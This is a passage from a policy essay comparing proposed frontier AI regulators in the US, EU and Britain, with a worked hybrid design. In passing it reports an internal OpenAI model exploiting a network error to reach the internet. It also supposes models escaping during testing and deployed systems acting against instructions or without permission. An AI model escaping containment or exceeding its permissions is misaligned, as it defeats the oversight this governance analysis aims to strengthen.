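The worry is weaker in California because SB 53 took no powers from the agencies that deal with discrimination or consumer fraud. It could still use up legislators' time and attention. To show that, a critic would need to find bills on ordinary harms that failed because SB 53 took their place. Evidence that legislators talked a great deal about catastrophe would not be enough.

### What is known about results

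The AI Office has produced questions, procedures and a place for companies to send reports. Constantin reports that by October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations might soon follow. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post". That is a poor start for a regime meant to give early warning, though the incident happened just before the office got its enforcement powers and may fall outside the reporting duty.

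Published safety plans are weak evidence of success too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary frameworks for dangerous capabilities before SB 53 or the EU's Code existed. The laws may usefully stop companies from quietly abandoning those promises, but if a company publishes roughly the same plan in 2026 as it did in 2024, the plan doesn't show that the law made its models safer.

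Researchers also disagree about how far EU rules can change models outside Europe. One argument reviewed by Schwab and colleagues is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so European standards would spread to everyone. That would be a large benefit for countries like Britain, which would get safer models without passing a law.

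The best evidence would be a model that a company changed, delayed or withheld because the AI Office had tested it or questioned the company's own tests. Some of that evidence may stay hidden, since the Act requires officials to keep what they learn from developers confidential. The Commission could still publish how many models it has tested itself, how many serious problems it found and how many of those problems the developers fixed.

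## Proposed designs and the arguments for each

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, and in the second half of 2026 American politicians, scholars and AI companies proposed many versions of one. In Britain, a member of the House of Lords has been campaigning for an AI authority since 2023. None of the proposed bodies exists yet, so the case for each rests on expert argument and comparisons with regulators in other fields.

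### A commission for AI

The most conventional design is a federal agency, which the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The agency, preferably with about five members, could investigate AI companies, demand regular reports, write binding rules and fine companies that broke them. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether companies would need a licence and whether they would fund the commission, and calls the whole list tentative.

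Congress would know whom to blame if such a commission missed a dangerous model. But Sunstein wants it to respond to growing public concern about AI as well as to current risks, and that could cover almost anything. If 10,000 people complained about deepfakes and nobody reported an escaping AI, most of the staff would work on deepfakes under the multitask model. Sunstein's 16 design notes don't include a protected budget for catastrophic risk.

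They also don't divide the work between the commission and domestic regulators such as the FTC or the bank supervisors. The only officials Sunstein suggests the commission consult are those responsible for defence, foreign affairs, trade and the budget. Sunstein cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, so critics who consider that agency too cautious would probably say the same of the new one. Sunstein's suggested duty to weigh costs and benefits partly answers this objection, but it would be hard to apply to disasters whose likelihood nobody has managed to estimate.

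### Three plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI to consider by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

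Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models. The original version, from July, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would have displaced the Californian and New York laws. It would also have let people report incidents confidentially but would not have protected employees who did so from losing their jobs, according to the critique *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan wrote the original with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revision.

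In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for the act to include rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The Hugging Face breach supports the proposal, because a regulator that evaluated only models ready for release could miss an escape during testing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations to do the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

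The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which might have given Hugging Face a simpler claim against OpenAI.

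The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No sector regulator has a similar power, and it is hard to see which one could sensibly use it.

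Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Commerce Department is also an imperfect place for a safety regulator because its main job is to promote American business. Investigators criticised the offshore drilling agency for combining promotion with safety regulation. Giving the regulator a separate budget within the department would reduce this problem but not remove it.

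All three were still proposals in early December. A new Congress meets in January, with Democrats in control, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Other lawmakers have proposed placing oversight elsewhere in government or granting narrower powers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a dedicated programme of compulsory testing inside the Department of Energy, which already runs national laboratories and works on nuclear weapons. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, but their September draft would have overridden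 state AI laws (Stan 2026, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A power to block models can also be so narrow that officials could hardly ever use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Those are the right dangers to cover, but OpenAI's warning signs in May would probably not have met the test, because there was no sign then of imminent harm on that scale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous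 model than it is now.

### An industry-funded regulator

In July the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that nearly every American brokerage firm must join and fund. FINRA inspects its members, writes rules for them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop the AI version, which would also have reported to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials had not decided how to fund it or what it would test.

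AI companies had their own reasons to like the idea. In June, American export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had changed a model before release at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a regulator with published rules would at least be more predictable.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to sell models in the United States (Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

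Thomas (2026) makes the fullest argument for this kind of body in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas thinks competition is the main obstacle to safety, since a company that spends longer on testing releases its models later and loses customers. If every leading developer had to join and follow the same rules, none would lose customers to the others by being careful. Thomas would limit the body to catastrophic risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and autonomous AI behaviour, and leave out jobs and copyright.

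Under Thomas's plan, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, its developer would have to run further tests and show the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the self-regulator could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the self-regulator did nothing, a new federal agency could go to court. The self-regulator could update its tests immediately, but the agency could reverse the change for a limited period.

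This design would protect funding for catastrophic risk better than most, because the fees would not depend on Congress and its narrow remit would leave little else to spend them on. Fees could also pay for specialists who wouldn't work for a government salary. FINRA, which charges fees to the firms it oversees, has a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. A few giant companies could strongly influence the people who are supposed to be able to stop their products. Thomas proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an assertive federal agency. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that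 only neutral sources fund the writing of safety standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

Its other objection, which has no parallel in finance, is that a body that tested every leading model before release would learn things that foreign spies badly wanted to know. If it kept its findings too secret, hospitals and power companies might not hear about a danger in time, but if it shared them too freely, it could help an attacker.

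### The case for existing law

People can prefer existing law and still take catastrophic risk seriously. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. His remedy, in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), is to give those institutions better help.

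Frazier proposes that Congress charter several private evaluators, each specialising in one danger and answering to an agency that already works on it. A cyber evaluator might answer to CISA and a biological one to the health department. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing them. The evaluators could research, test and audit, but a federal agency would have to make, or promptly review, any decision to punish a company or block a model.

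The case for this arrangement is strong. A health official who has spent years on pathogens is better placed than a general AI regulator to notice that a biology test is too easy. Several evaluators can check one another's work, so one bad test is less likely to mislead everybody. Frazier also thinks a single self-regulator would not stay flexible. Congress gave the SEC much more control over the securities industry's self-regulators in 1975, after experience exposed gaps in their work. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a company out of the market would face similar demands for appeals and federal approval, which would slow it down.

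Frazier names loss of control as a real risk, but the plan assigns no agency to it, and none is an obvious choice. Frazier also acknowledges that a company might try to have a model classed under the most lenient evaluator.

Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry, is more sceptical of new regulation and thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws to the uses of AI in each sector. Regulating uses has advantages for ordinary harms, because a court can tell whether a lender discriminated without deciding how capable its model was. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves is much harder to define. Lorica asks whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program.

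Yet Lorica, who prefers sector rules and doubts that catastrophe is likely, supports some rules specifically for developers: security requirements for the places where companies train models, compulsory reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and access to those models for independent testers. Existing sector regulators mostly can't impose these duties. One reason for Lorica's support is a September incident in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some training.

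In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) objects instead to presidential control. In June the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of federal agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Gadinis points out that this would apply to a cabinet department, the office that the Senate's Republican leader wants, and the Treasury's version of FINRA, which by September would have reported to a Treasury official. A president could press any of them to allow or block the sale of a company's model.

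Gadinis would instead copy accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. The profession's international board began as a club in 1973 and became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did. AI companies already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, but they lack a common written standard and outside reviewers to verify that each company has met it.

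This would make it harder for a president to rewrite a safety test. But the accounting board became independent only after pressure from the SEC, which shows why a government regulator is hard to avoid. Auditors who discovered that a company had skipped a test would also still need someone with the power to stop the release. Presidential control is no reason to prefer sector regulators, because the president can dismiss the heads of most of those too. Dividing the work among several agencies might make interference more visible, but a president could still give them all the same instruction.

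### A British authority to look for gaps

Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in 2023 to create a British AI Authority that would work alongside existing regulators. It would make sure they took account of AI and handled it in compatible ways, analyse gaps in their responsibilities, review whether existing laws suited AI, and monitor risks across the economy. Businesses that developed or used AI would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their systems.

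Holmes argues in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that Britain relies on several regulators without AI expertise, and that some uses of AI have no competent regulator. After a failure, an AI Authority could at least tell Parliament which regulator should have acted. It could also look for patterns that a bank, a hospital and a power company would each miss.

However, finding gaps is easier than closing them. Ministers and a Commons committee had identified several by November 2026, but the main ones remained open. Another list of gaps might put pressure on ministers, especially if it came out every year, but the Authority's main functions would not include stopping a dangerous model.

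The bill also gives the Authority a very wide range of work, including help for companies testing new products, public education and records of the material used to train models. That could easily leave only a handful of people working on catastrophic risk. Ministers could change the Authority's functions or dissolve it, with Parliament's approval. Private members' bills seldom become law, so the design may matter mainly as a model for a government bill.

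### The Joint Commitment

The White House and some of the leading AI companies have agreed on a voluntary alternative, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), also at the Cato Institute, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono welcomes it in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

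A voluntary agreement can start while Congress is still debating, and the people who know a model best can revise the safeguards without waiting for a new rule. But it gives a government less to enforce if companies change their minds. Thomas writes that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were proceeding without one, and that OpenAI shortened its testing before release. A joint promise should be more stable than one company's promise, but it is weakest when a company believes a rival is about to break it.

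The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How many companies meet the deadline will matter less than whether the auditors can see internal models and what happens if they object to one.

### The designs compared

The table applies the three claims to the main proposals and to a hybrid that combines a central body with existing regulators.

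| Design | Does it protect time and money for catastrophic harm? | Does it name who answers for failure? | Does it reach risks without a home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Not by itself, because it covers AI in general | Yes, the commission | Yes, if its rules cover testing as well as release |
| FINRA-style regulator | Yes in Thomas's version, through fees and a narrow remit | Partly, because a federal agency shares the decisions | Yes, once membership is compulsory |
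| Revised FRONTIER Act | Partly, through a focus on advanced models | Yes, the Commerce regulator | Partly, since it can block models but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, the licensing regulator | Yes, at release |
| SAFE AI Act | Partly, with evaluators inside companies | Yes, mainly the Commerce Secretary | Yes, including internal use, but mostly after 18 months |
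| Frazier's specialised evaluators | Partly, since the evaluators specialise but their supervising agencies have other work | Yes for biology and cyberattacks | Not clearly for loss of control |
| Gadinis's standards board and auditors | Yes, for the work of checking | Partly, because auditors don't decide on release | Only risks that the standard covers |
| British AI Authority | No, its duties are very broad | Partly, for finding gaps | It can find them but has little power to act |
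| Joint Commitment | Not in law | Not in law | Only as far as companies cooperate |
| Hybrid | Yes, if the central body has a reserved budget | Yes, if the law settles who leads | Yes, at the model layer |

Most of the designs address the second and third claims better than the first. A legislature can name a responsible official and grant a power in a few sentences, but it has to fund staff every year.

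### How a hybrid would work

In a hybrid design, a central body supervises the developers of general-purpose models, existing regulators supervise the uses, and the law requires both to share what they learn. The EU already has much of this structure. Britain could adopt it by giving the AI Security Institute legal powers or by creating a new central body.

For example, a British bank, hospital and power company might all use the same American developer's model. Before the model's release, the central body would test whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and would inspect the environment in which the developer tested the model's ability to hack. It could order the developer to fix any problems it found. The FCA would check whether the bank could explain its loan decisions, the MHRA whether the hospital's scan-reading tool was accurate, and Ofgem whether the power company could run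 its network without AI. These regulators would not repeat the central body's tests.

Suppose the developer updates the model and, in the same week, the bank's system approves loans above its limit, the hospital's tool ignores an instruction and the power company's planner changes a repair schedule without permission. Each organisation tells its own regulator. Under the duty to share information, each regulator must tell the central body within, say, three days about any case in which a general-purpose model acted against instructions. The central body sees that all three cases began with the same update and orders the developer to withdraw it. The MHRA then works out how the hospital will read its scans in the meantime, which the central body lacks the expertise to do.

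### Where a hybrid could fail

The line between a model and its use can be unclear. A software company might take a general-purpose model, train it further on medical records and sell it to hospitals. If the adapted model then gives dangerous advice about viruses, the developer, the software company and the hospital could blame one another, and so could their regulators. The original FRONTIER Act counts later modifications towards its compute threshold, which helps to decide whether the Act covers a model but not necessarily who should fix it.

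The law could make the central body responsible for any urgent case until it agreed in writing to hand the case over. A minister could settle disputes within a few days. Both bodies should still be free to investigate, because overlap does little harm at that stage. It becomes dangerous when a company receives contradictory orders or none.

Existing regulators might also do less once a central body exists. An energy regulator with two AI specialists could reasonably move them to billing complaints if it thought the central body was monitoring AI models. Suppose sector regulators currently notice 40% of dangerous failures, and a new central body independently notices 50%. Together they would notice 70%. If the sector regulators halved their effort and noticed only 20%, the total would fall to 60%, still above the original 40%. But if the central body was weak and noticed only 10%, the total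 would be 28%, worse than with no central body. If sector regulators cut back that much, the central body would have to notice at least 25% of failures by itself to keep the total at 40% or more.

A legislature could reduce this risk by keeping each regulator's legal duties unchanged and stating that approval of a model doesn't mean that every use of it is safe. An auditor could compare how much staff time regulators spent on severe AI risks before and after the central body opened.

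Sharing information also takes staff time. If 20 regulators each forwarded 50 reports a month and every report took half a day to check, the central body would need about 25 people to check them, more than half as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. A duty to forward everything would therefore take specialists away from testing models. A narrower duty would take less staff time, but its drafters would have to guess what unfamiliar failures might look like in order to define which reports must be forwarded.

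Secrecy could stop the central body from sharing information with regulators. If it found that a model could break a common form of encryption, security officials might not want it to tell 20 regulators. It might be able to tell the FCA to make banks update their software without explaining why, but a bank would probably give an unexplained warning less priority. Some staff at each major regulator would need security clearance before such a case arose.

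The new central body might also hire the people existing regulators need. There are few specialists in frontier AI, and Ofgem may be unable to replace one who leaves for a better-paid job at the central body. Staff could instead spend a year or two there and then return, as long as their regulator kept a post for them.
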